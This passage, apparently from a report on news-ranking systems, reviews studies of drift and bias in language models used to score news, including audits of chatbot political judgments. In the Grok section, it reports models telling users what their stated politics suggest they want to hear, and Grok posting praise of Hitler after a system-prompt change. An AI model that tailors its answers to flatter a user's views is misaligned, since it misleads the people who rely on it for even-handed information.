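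Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight would leave the order of posts unchanged. Between August and December, the value of copying a link fell from 40 likes to about 28, and the penalty for "not interested" fell from 86 likes to 79. If copying a link was already worth 20 points in August, a like was worth 0.5 points then, and the "not interested" penalty would have grown in points over the same period. X's engineers presumably chose these weights deliberately, so the changes are not themselves drift, but their effects on the mix of posts might be.

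The weights are also only part of the calculation, because they multiply predictions that retraining can change. Outsiders may now be able to test for such changes. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A tester could give each new release the same posts and user histories and compare how it ranks the posts. This would detect drift in the public version, provided X releases each retrained model along with the code.

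The public version may differ from the one X runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check. Volunteers could do a rougher check by capturing their feeds, as the participants did in 2023, and comparing the order with what the public ranker produces from the same posts. They would need X to give them the data it holds on them, because the ranker's predictions depend on each user's history.

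## Language models that score and rank news

X's engineers choose weights for predicted reactions, and outsiders have to work out which values those weights reflect. A newsroom with a language model can start from the values instead, by writing them into the model's instructions. Public broadcasters in Europe have tried this. They share about 2,000 new stories a day, far more than an editor can read, through a project called A European Perspective. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025), who both work for the broadcasters' association, the European Broadcasting Union, describe software that uses language models to score each story against four editorial criteria.

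### From editorial values to a prompt

Senior editors from the participating broadcasters began drafting the criteria in 2022:

- in-depth analysis: the story explains an important issue through expert analysis based on facts
- diversity: it covers an under-reported community and adds new voices
- cross-border relevance: it matters to people across Europe, even if the event is local
- forward looking: it presents constructive or innovative responses to widely shared problems

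Editors received short definitions because they could draw on their own experience, while the models received longer ones with examples. Each criterion lists five features, and a story earns one point for each feature it has. For diversity, the features are a focus on an ethnic or linguistic minority, a focus on a disadvantaged age group or a disability, a focus on a gender or sexual minority, a personal testimony, and an account of the community's vulnerability.

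A report from a Roma village could therefore earn three points, and only a story about three kinds of group at once could earn five. A report on isolated farmers might well fit the short definition but could earn at most two. Under the models' instructions for in-depth analysis, an article credited only to a news agency also does not count as an expert voice. The editors' guide has no such condition. Some of the gap between editors and models may therefore come from how the values were turned into a prompt.

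For the test, Mel and Noir drew 30 articles at random and had them translated into English. They invited 30 editors, and 27 took part. Eight models scored the same articles: GPT-4o, two versions of Meta's Llama, Mistral Large, Mistral Nemo, Command R+, Qwen 2.5 and WizardLM-2. Each model had to write out its reasons before giving a score from 0 to 5.

### How closely the editors agreed

Mel and Noir measured inter-rater agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between articles with the differences between people rating the same article. They used a version that describes how reliable the panel's average is:

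reliability = *A* / (*A* + (*S* + *D*) / *k*)

Here *A* is the variance between articles, *S* is the variance from some editors being stricter than others, *D* is the remaining disagreement, and *k* is the number of editors. Setting *k* to 1 gives the reliability of a single editor's score. Mel and Noir dropped from the calculation any editors with too many missing ratings, so the last column below is based on an assumed 15 remaining editors.

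| Criterion | Reliability of the panel's average | Reliability of one editor's score, if *k* was 15 |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Diversity | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Forward looking | 0.75 | 0.16 |

By the usual standards, the reliability of the panel's average scores is good or excellent, except for "forward looking", where it is on the border between moderate and good. But averages can be reliable even when individual raters disagree a lot, because their disagreements partly cancel out. A newsroom that replaced the panel with one editor would have a much less reliable standard for comparison.

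This limits how well anyone could measure a model's drift from "the editors' values". One editor's diversity scores averaged 0.18 and another's averaged 3.2. If a panel of ten editors each rated every article, replacing the first editor with the second would raise the average diversity score by about 0.3 points, even though nobody had changed their mind. A model whose scores stayed the same would then seem to have become stricter.

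Comparing the order of the articles instead of their scores would solve this only if every editor had rated every article. The editors completed 68.9 percent of the ratings, so an article could rank higher because lenient editors happened to rate it.

Even a perfect model, one that gave every article the average score that all such editors in Europe would give it, would not match this panel exactly. Its scores would correlate with the panel's at about 0.86 on forward looking and about 0.97 on in-depth analysis, the square roots of the panel's reliability on each. If next year's correlation on forward looking were 0.80, a newsroom would have to rule out a change of panel before attributing the result to the model.

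A fixed test deck would avoid much of this difficulty, because the newsroom could compare the model's current scores with its earlier ones. Editors would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement.

### Comparing two lists of five

Mel and Noir also ranked the articles by their average scores and compared each model's top five with the editors'. Precision@5 is the share of the model's five that are also in the editors' five. NDCG@5 (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also depends on the order of the model's list. Its numerator is the sum of the editors' average scores for the stories on that list, each divided by the base-2 logarithm of one more than the story's position. Its denominator is the same sum for the best possible list.

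Suppose the editors' five favourite stories have average scores of 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2. A model swaps the first two and gives fourth place to a story that the editors scored only 1.

| Position | Multiplier | Editors' score, best list | Result | Editors' score, model's list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 3.5 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 3.5 | 2.21 | 4.0 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
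| 4 | 0.431 | 2.5 | 1.08 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 2.5 | 0.97 |
| Total | | | 9.56 | | 8.92 |

NDCG@5 is 8.92 / 9.56, or 0.93, and Precision@5 is 0.8. If the model put the weak story first and moved the first three stories down a place, NDCG@5 would fall to 0.78 but Precision@5 would stay at 0.8.

| Model | Stories shared with the editors' top five | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 0.95 |
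| Mistral Nemo | 4 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.91 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.81 |
| WizardLM-2 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.51 |

Mel and Noir report a precision of 0.75 for the two best models, but precision on a list of five can only be a multiple of 0.2. Their published lists show four matches, which is a precision of 0.8.

Five articles drawn at random from 30 would include at least four of the editors' favourites less than once in 1,000 draws, so the best models clearly did better than chance. They would include at least two in about 18 percent of draws, so the overlap for the weakest three models could plausibly be due to chance.

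Thirty articles is still few for detecting drift. Changing one story in the top five can shift precision by 0.2, and the editors' fifth and sixth choices may have had nearly the same average score. Editors gave a zero in 55 percent of their diversity ratings, so a change in how a model scores diverse stories would show up in only a few articles. The top five also combine all four criteria, so a model could start scoring diversity lower and analysis higher, and its list might hardly change.

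Six of the eight models put the same article, number 28, in their top five, but the editors did not. A newsroom that used a second model to check the first could easily miss a preference they share.

The broadcasters have since begun to use the scores. According to Digital News Hub's *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, an undated description of the project, editors can see why a story received its scores and adjust them, and their corrections help improve the system. The hub is testing the scores as a way to preselect stories for its public page. If corrections change the system, the hub will need to keep both the original and the adjusted scores. A rise in the number of corrections would then be an early sign that the model or the editors had changed.

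### Putting more of the judgment into words

Better guidelines can reduce disagreement among editors. For *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts judged the quality of sources, first with initial guidelines and then with refined ones. Their agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A newsroom that rewrites its guidelines should have the old articles rated again before comparing a model's earlier and later results, because the new guidelines may change how editors rate the same article.

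Some editorial judgment may be impossible to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used records of real choices, including which articles news sites placed on their home pages, to compare models that had only explicit criteria with models trained directly on the texts and outcomes. In journalism, the explicit criteria captured at least 85 percent of the preference. They also found that the more weight a model gave to written criteria, the more of the unwritten preference it lost. Replacing an editor's judgment with a prompt that describes it could therefore change what a newsroom favours from the first day.

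### Newsworthiness to the nearest point

In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested models on the narrower task of finding promising leads in a large set of trade articles for a reporter covering generative AI in newsrooms. Their prompt defined newsworthiness by relevance to current issues, the number of people affected, potential for controversy, and appeal to a general audience, which counted double.

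Three of the researchers picked out 75 examples of AI use from 20 articles and rated each from 1 to 5. Five OpenAI models then rated the same examples. The models' ratings were within one point of the humans' average for 72 to 92 percent of the examples, but matched it exactly for only 14 to 46 percent.

The first of these figures overstates the models' skill. The published error figures imply that the human averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.67 points. If those averages were normally distributed, a program that gave every example the mean score would have been within one point about 86 percent of the time. The correlations, from 0.23 to 0.52, are better evidence that the models could, to some extent, tell stronger leads from weaker ones.

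The human raters hardly agreed with each other either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 across pairs of raters. No model could therefore have matched all of them closely, as with the broadcasters' panel.

Hagar and colleagues then ran the system for a week with o3, a model that had done well in the first test. It found 274 examples in 89 articles, and a reporter on the research team rated a random sample of 20. The model's average rating was 3.27 and the reporter's was 3.47, but only 47 percent of the individual ratings were within a point of each other. The model gave high ratings to vague descriptions of new technology and low ones to tools that were already having an effect in a newsroom. The model also found three leads that the reporter rated highly and had not known about.

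These results support using the model to discard obvious noise and having a reporter choose from what remains. Tracking only the average score would be a poor way to detect drift, because the average could stay near 3.3 even if the model came to favour quite different stories.

### Preferences that no prompt asked for

The broadcasters and the news-discovery team told the models what to value. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) varied that instruction to learn which preferences a model would show regardless of the instruction. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model picked ten posts from 100 chosen at random. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of model, platform and prompt, for a total of 5,400 lists of ten.

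Five of the six prompts each specified a different kind of post: of general interest, popular, engaging, informative, or likely to cause debate. The sixth, "neutral" prompt was just "Rank these posts." The models received up to 200 characters of each post, without the author's name or the number of likes. Other software had scored the posts for traits such as polarization and toxicity, so the researchers could compare the chosen posts with the full set on those traits.

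| Trait | Prompt with the largest increase | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization, from 0 to 1 | Debate: +0.23 | Neutral: +0.21; informative: +0.15 |
| Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | Engaging: +0.10 | Informative: −0.09 |
| News and social issues, share of posts on X | Debate: +42 points | Neutral: +35 points; popular: −9 points |
| Left-leaning authors, share of posts on X | Debate: +17 points | Neutral: +14 points; popular: no change |

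The models preferred polarizing posts under most prompts, although this preference disappeared or reversed slightly in a few combinations. They leaned towards toxic and negative posts when asked for engaging ones, but avoided toxic posts and leaned slightly towards positive ones when asked for informative posts.

The neutral prompt produced the second-strongest preference for polarizing posts. All six prompts ended by asking for an order from "most to least relevant" without defining relevance, so its meaning depended on the models' training.

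Across all prompts, left-leaning authors wrote 17.9 percent of the candidate posts from X and about 27 percent of the selected posts, a selection ratio of 1.5. Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4 percent of the candidates and about 39 percent of the selected posts, a ratio of 0.9. Pagan and colleagues write that this inverts the platform's political composition, but on average right-leaning authors still wrote more of the selected posts than left-leaning authors did.

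The models had no information about who wrote each post, so the tilt must have come from the text. The tilt was largest under the two prompts that most favoured news and social issues, and absent under the popular prompt, which favoured them least. Part of it may reflect the subjects that left-leaning authors in this sample wrote about. The sample is also narrow, as only 279 people wrote the posts from X. Two small language models estimated these people's politics from their profiles and posts.

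### When the outlet's name decides

Unlike the posts in that test, news stories usually reach a model with the publisher's name attached. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested how much the name matters. They had ChatGPT write pairs of stories about the same event, attached an outlet's name to each, and asked 12 models which one they would publish based on journalistic standards. They repeated this with different outlets and with the order of the stories reversed. If names made no difference, each outlet's stories would be chosen about half the time.

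With several of the larger models, outlets' success rates were typically about 20 percentage points above or below 50 percent. Most of the smaller models had weaker preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time when its name appeared, but only 53 percent when its X account name appeared instead. The models' answers when asked to compare outlets directly did not reliably predict which ones they chose in practice. Mr. Gates's account of his prejudices was also a poor guide to what he printed.

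Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents coverage from the left, centre and right side by side. The models chose fewer articles from the right even when the outlets' names were hidden, and showing the names widened the gap. When the researchers swapped the names, many choices followed the name, and a right-leaning article became more likely to be chosen under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Auditors who leave the names on can therefore mistake a preference for certain publishers for a preference for certain political content.

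Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about news sources did little, and sometimes strengthened their preference for sources on the left and centre. Telling a model what to consider worked better in a separate test with Amazon sellers, where GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48 percent of the time without guidance and 70 percent when told to base its choice on price. A newsroom that wants a model to rank stories by their text alone can remove the source names first.

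A newsroom might not want to remove a model's preferences for particular publishers, since a publisher's record is useful evidence of accuracy, and Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are bad. But the newsroom should record which details the model receives. If a technician adds the publisher's name to the data feed, the ranking could change that same day, even if the stories, prompt and model stay the same.

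### Where chatbots get their news

A chatbot with web search also chooses among publishers, usually without showing the user which ones it left out. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six such systems from February 9 to 22, 2026: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, two versions of Gemini 3, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o mini. Each day the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's reports by six regional BBC services, for a total of 2,100 questions.

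Accuracy was 89 to 91 percent for five of the services but 79 percent for Hindi, where every system did worst. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but had trouble finding the right article. In answers to the Hindi questions, they cited English-language Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, though Wikipedia made up only 3.1 percent of the citations. On one question, about Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors, the BBC's Hindi report gave 7 percent, while the English sources that a chatbot found gave 10 to 12 percent.

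Two features of the test probably made the gap look larger. First, the BBC's Hindi service carried more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on these in every language. Hindi still trailed when the comparison was limited to a single topic, such as education. Second, all the questions were sent from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages.

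The systems also drew on different publishers for the same questions. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, while Claude never did. Suzgun and colleagues think access probably explains this difference as much as search quality does, because the BBC restricts automated copying of its site and AI companies differ in how far they comply. A new licensing agreement could change which publishers' journalism a chatbot's users see, even if its language model stayed the same.

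### Baselines with a date

None of these studies measured drift, because each compared models with editors, the available material or each other during a single period. Pagan and colleagues note that their model versions date from December 2025 and January 2026, and Suzgun and colleagues warn that a provider can change a search index or a safety filter without changing the model's name. If someone finds next year that a newsroom's model favors polarizing stories, these studies make it plausible that it always did. The newsroom could show that the tendency had grown only by comparing the model's current choices with its own record from an earlier date.

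Such a record is hard to create afterwards. Researchers could recalculate Mr. Gates's preferences decades later because White had published the column inches, but once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can use it to rank news.

Tests for drift could start from published materials. Mel and Noir released their articles with the editors' and models' scores, and Pagan and colleagues fixed the random draws so that others can present the same posts again. Khan and colleagues released software that collects new articles from AllSides, which lowers the risk that a model has already seen them in training. To detect drift, a tester would also need to keep the old articles as a fixed test set.

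## Chatbots whose judgments changed while their names did not

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, independent researcher Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each scored 40 actions of the last four US administrations from −5 to +5 for their effect on the country over 50 years, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Vasilyev collected all 16,500 judgments through the ordinary chat interfaces, using a fresh temporary chat each time.

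These scores measure how much an action mattered, which is only one part of newsworthiness. But the questions stayed the same all month, as in a fixed test deck.

### Separating movement from noise

If *v*(*t*, *i*) is a chatbot's score for one action on day *t* in run *i*, the drift over *d* days is the average of

|*v*(*t* + *d*, *i*) − *v*(*t*, *j*)|

over every pair of days that lie *d* days apart and all four pairings of their runs. For *d* = 0, Vasilyev compares only the two runs of the same day.

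Suppose a chatbot scores an action twice, minutes apart, and gives it 3 both times. 25 days later it scores the action twice again and gives it 3 and 2. The four pairings of an earlier score with a later one differ by 0, 1, 0 and 1 points, so the measured drift is the average, 0.5. The two scores from the same day differ by 0 on the first day and by 1 on the second, which also averages 0.5. This same-day difference is the noise floor, the variation to expect when neither the question nor, presumably, the software has changed. The measured drift is no larger than the noise floor, so there is no sign that the chatbot's judgment changed.

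| Comparison | Average difference in action scores (points) | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | Mistral, 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | Mistral, about 1.0 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 | The two Opus settings, 0.38 |

For most of them, waiting nearly a month changed a judgment less than switching to another company's chatbot.

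However, the same-day floor is a little too low. Both runs on a given day listed the actions in the same order, but the order changed from one day to the next. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, and Vasilyev thinks the new order is the most likely reason. Consecutive days are therefore a fairer baseline. Excluding Mistral, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap between runs increased from one day to 25.

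Those increases understate how far the scores moved, because random variation partly hides a small shift. If the variation was roughly normal and scores from consecutive days differed by 0.45 points, an increase of 0.10 would mean every score had moved by nearly 0.4 points, which is still small on a scale with 11 steps.

Stable scores can still be biased. All five configurations gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and both Trump administrations negative ones. Vasilyev warns that models trained on similar data may share the same errors. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, had also helped choose the actions that were scored.

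### Three changes behind the same names

Vasilyev also asked the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Sonnet 5's answer was usually January 2026, but on six days between September 18 and 24 it was August 2026. Its other answers changed on the same days.

| Daily average | Six "August" days | 23 "January" days | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of comments (characters) | 82.5 | 71.0 | under 0.0001 |
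| Score for reforms | 3.41 | 3.67 | 0.0004 |
| How contested it rated the reforms | 3.49 | 3.78 | under 0.0001 |
| Actions scored zero | 4.6% | 2.1% | 0.02 |

The *p* values come from a permutation test. If the reported cutoff had nothing to do with the judgments, any six of the 29 days could equally well have been the "August" days. (Vasilyev left out one day on which Sonnet gave both answers.) For each of the 475,020 ways to choose six days from 29, Vasilyev calculated the difference between those six days and the other 23. The *p* value is the share of choices with a difference at least as large as the real one. For the reform scores, roughly 190 choices had a difference that large.

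The test treats the days as interchangeable, but the "August" days came close together, so anything else that affected Sonnet that week would also have produced a low *p* value. A stricter test could keep the pattern of days intact and shift it along the calendar, but with 29 positions its *p* value could not fall below about 0.03. Better evidence comes from September 22, in the middle of the episode, when Sonnet reported January again for one day. The length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were also returned to normal that day, then departed from it again the next. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

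Mistral's change was larger and lasted for the rest of the month. On September 27 the company moved the account to a new version of its chat product, and the main visible sign was a renamed option. The average action score, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Confidence fell by about a point, and the comments became three to four times longer. A newsroom using such scores to select everything rated 3 or higher could have seen its list shrink overnight.

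This single step also explains why Mistral's drift seemed to grow steadily. Only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days spans the change, compared with 14 of the 16 pairs that are 14 days apart and every pair at least 16 days apart. The measured drift therefore rises with the gap between days, even though the chatbot changed only once. A tester also needs to plot the daily averages to tell a single step from a gradual change.

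The third change appeared only in the judgments, while the model's reported cutoff and the length of its comments stayed the same. On five days between September 15 and 21, Opus 5 was markedly more neutral at both effort settings. At the higher setting, it gave 14 percent of the actions a score of zero, compared with 2.5 percent or less on other days. The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5. Anthropic's published instructions for the model did not change that month, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

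Vasilyev had picked out the five days by looking at the data, so testing them against the rest would have exaggerated the evidence. The test instead compared all nine days before the release with all 21 days from the release onward. This counted four ordinary days as part of the episode, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly.

A monthly average can easily obscure a five-day episode. Someone who tested Opus once that month, on a random day, would have had a one-in-six chance of testing it during the episode and might then have mistaken its answers for the model's normal ones.

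### What a model's name refers to

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes version drift, where a name still refers to the same model, from product drift, where it no longer does. Anthropic caused version drift on July 1, 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but a new safety filter. Google caused product drift on October 8, 2026, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so software that requested the old model kept working but used the new one.

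Facchini found that providers date product drift in changelogs and on deprecation pages but rarely date version drift. OpenAI, for instance, states only that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. A newsroom can therefore watch for product drift by reading the provider's notices, but will usually have to run its own tests to find version drift.

The outputs alone aren't enough to tell the two apart, because a provider might also replace a model without announcing it, so Vasilyev's Sonnet and Opus episodes are hard to classify. The Mistral episode looks more like product drift, since the old chat mode ran on the company's Magistral models and the documentation for the new mode does not name its model.

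In Facchini's own test, a model read a startup's pitch and its founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, in 216 combinations with 25 calls each. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total. By the second round, three of the four original models were no longer available in the same way.

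| Model tested in September 2025 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting company withdrew it from the service Facchini had used on May 14, 2026 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | Mistral retired it on May 31, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on June 1, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Still available in September 2026; OpenAI plans to shut it down on January 14, 2027 |

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua an average of €16,950 more than founders from less prestigious universities. A year later, the same dated version with an identical prompt gave them €12,966 more. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amounts. Five weeks later it was 0.38, so the fall over the year was about ten times the change between the last two rounds.

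The exact size of the fall is uncertain. It is statistically significant if every call counts as separate evidence. But the calls used only 36 founder names, and after allowing for this, chance can't be ruled out for the university premium tested on its own. Tested together, the nine effects that Facchini measured did change (*p* = 0.005). For example, an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over white American ones had disappeared. Facchini also had no record from the provider of which model answered in 2025, and relied on the code that sent the requests to identify it.

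Some of the newer models changed more in five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's university premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini reads the fall as instability, which would have been easy to mistake for drift without the comparison between halves.

On the original pitch, every model favoured founders from prestigious universities in every round, so replacing a model did not remove the preference. But it could change whether the preference mainly affected who was funded or how much they received. The older DeepSeek model funded these founders only 7 percentage points more often than others, but gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often, but gave them only about €9,000 more.

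### From startups to stories

A newsroom that ranks stories with one of these models depends on the same names, redirects and shutdown dates as an investor does. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model, and in the two cases Facchini could check, they gave less than they had promised. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, so a model could be replaced while its audit is still accepted. This also affects who is liable once a test no longer describes the model in use.

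The preference itself is harder to apply to news. A university in a founder's profile is rather like an outlet's name on a story, because either can change the decision even when the rest of the text stays the same. Khan and colleagues found that outlets' names swayed models in this way, so a preference for certain outlets might also persist when the model changes, but become stronger or weaker.

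The four-fifths figure shouldn't be applied to news rankers. When Facchini tried six different pitches, the premium varied within most models by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7. If the size of the effect depends that much on which startup is pitched, it doesn't show how much a news ranker would change.

The DeepSeek result suggests that a newsroom should give old and new models the same fixed test deck and record both which stories they select and where they place them. A new model might stop ranking one outlet's stories higher and start leaving out other outlets' stories instead. A newsroom that checked only the order of the stories on its page would think the preference had gone.

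### Longer records of political answers

The most intensive record of this kind comes from the 2024 US presidential election. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for instance with "I am a Democrat" in front. They put the resulting set of over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12. The study cost them $33,482, on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

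Eight of the models had no internet access, so they could not have received news about the campaign unless the provider changed something. To compare thousands of free-text answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to the same question.

The researchers found abrupt shifts in the offline models on September 3, September 24 and October 2, but could explain only the last, when OpenAI switched the name GPT-4o from its May version to its August version. The September 3 shift affected several Claude and GPT models at once, and it would be odd for two rival companies to change their models on the same day. A change in the researchers' own software may have caused it, particularly as the study moved to a different Perplexity model around that date. Anyone who runs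 such a test for months should log changes to the testing software as carefully as changes to the models.

An embedding can show that answers changed without showing whether the change matters. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began its answer to a question about vote shares by explaining that an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards it typically began with an apology and declined to predict, but a reader would have learned much the same from either answer.

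Refusals are easier to interpret. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats queries on hundreds of social topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion. Its refusals were back to their usual level a week later, so a monthly test could have missed the change. Metaxa and Engler think such changes may reflect company policy, but accept that the timing doesn't prove it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also reports a sharp rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel that did not occur in GPT-5, so models from the same company can change independently.

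In the longest weekly record, *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics over 36 weeks, based on real changes in regulation. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became less certain and more hedged.

The two trends may be connected. Most chatbots start left of centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight models there and found the eighth, Grok, too variable to place on either side. If a left-leaning model begins to hedge more, its average score moves right, toward the centre, even if the opinions it expresses stay the same. Distinguishing this effect from a change in opinion requires counting hedged answers separately from answers that take a position.

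A model's measured political leaning can also depend on the kind of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models agreed with the left on general policy questions from a Swiss voting guide but moved toward the centre-right on actual referendums. One explanation is that they reject more proposals of every kind when the costs are spelled out. If a tester switched from general to specific questions halfway through a study, the models could appear to move right without having changed.

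### Grok, and changes an owner wants

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented its chatbot Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too "woke". Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, recounts that an early test nevertheless found Grok leaning left, and that the company promised in 2023 to make it more neutral. By 2025, its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right.

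Timoneda then compared two releases, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. In scripted conversations, a user revealed a view on abortion, asked whether it should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Each release had 50 conversations with each of five types of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

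Grok 3 seldom took a position until the user had pressed twice. When it did, it agreed with liberal and conservative users alike, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still moved toward conservatives, averaging 3.6 with moderate ones and 0.8 with strong ones. But it no longer moved toward strong liberals. Its averages with them ranged from 3.9 to 4.7, depending on how many times they had pressed.

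With refusals scored as 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. A chatbot that gives half its users a 9 and the other half a 1 averages 5, the same as one that refuses everybody. Timoneda contrasts such a chatbot with a newspaper, which has to print the same text for all its readers. To find drift in a chatbot, a tester has to keep both the questions and the users fixed and compare results for each type of user.

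The comparison has limits. Timoneda collected the February conversations before planning the main study, and a single model scored both sets. xAI released Grok 4 in between, so the change may have come before 4.3. The change went in the direction the owner has said he wants, but it might have been a side effect of other training.

Changes to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts, are better documented. In May 2025 xAI announced that someone had altered the prompt of Grok's account on X without authorization, so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing its prompts. That July, a published version included an instruction not to avoid making politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction within days, after Grok had posted praise of Hitler.

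The May change was drift, since nobody responsible for Grok had approved it. In July xAI chose the instruction but presumably did not choose the praise of Hitler, much as Facebook had chosen to reward comments but had not chosen to reward outrage. A published prompt gives outsiders a date and a wording to investigate, but they would still need the chatbot's answers from before and after the change to measure its effect. Changes made through training would not appear in the prompt.

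### What a developer's own test can settle

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want political neutrality, and both published tests of it in autumn 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that "ChatGPT shouldn’t have political bias in any direction." The test uses about 500 prompts, worded with five different political slants, and grades the answers for bias. OpenAI reports that its models were nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. The bias was usually a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or language that stirred up the user. Two GPT-5 models showed 30 percent less bias than their predecessors.

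Anthropic's test, published that November, uses paired prompts that request opposing positions, such as arguments for and against a policy. A grader then judges whether the model handled both equally well. The grader was a Claude model, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts using OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders differed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one answer, while polite and neutral, did not do what the user had asked.

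More data would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about what even-handedness means. A figure such as 30 percent also reflects a view of even-handedness, since it depends on how OpenAI chose to score opinions, omissions and tone.

If the prompts and the grader stay the same, a developer's test can answer the narrower question of whether a new release scores better or worse than the last one by the company's own definition. A developer can also do things outsiders can't, such as test a model before release, keep retired models for comparison, and switch a single filter on and off to find out what caused a change. With that access, Anthropic could probably explain the Opus episode of September 2026.

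The published tests can't detect whether a chatbot treats users differently, because each prompt stands alone and the model knows nothing else about the person asking. In Timoneda's main experiment, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 on abortion with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. These models are later than the ones the companies tested in 2025, so the results don't contradict the published scores.

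A score from the day of release also doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Anthropic has made its test public, so a newsroom could rerun it every month on the model it uses. It would have to save all the answers so that one grader could score the old and new ones together.

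## Newsrooms run by AI agents

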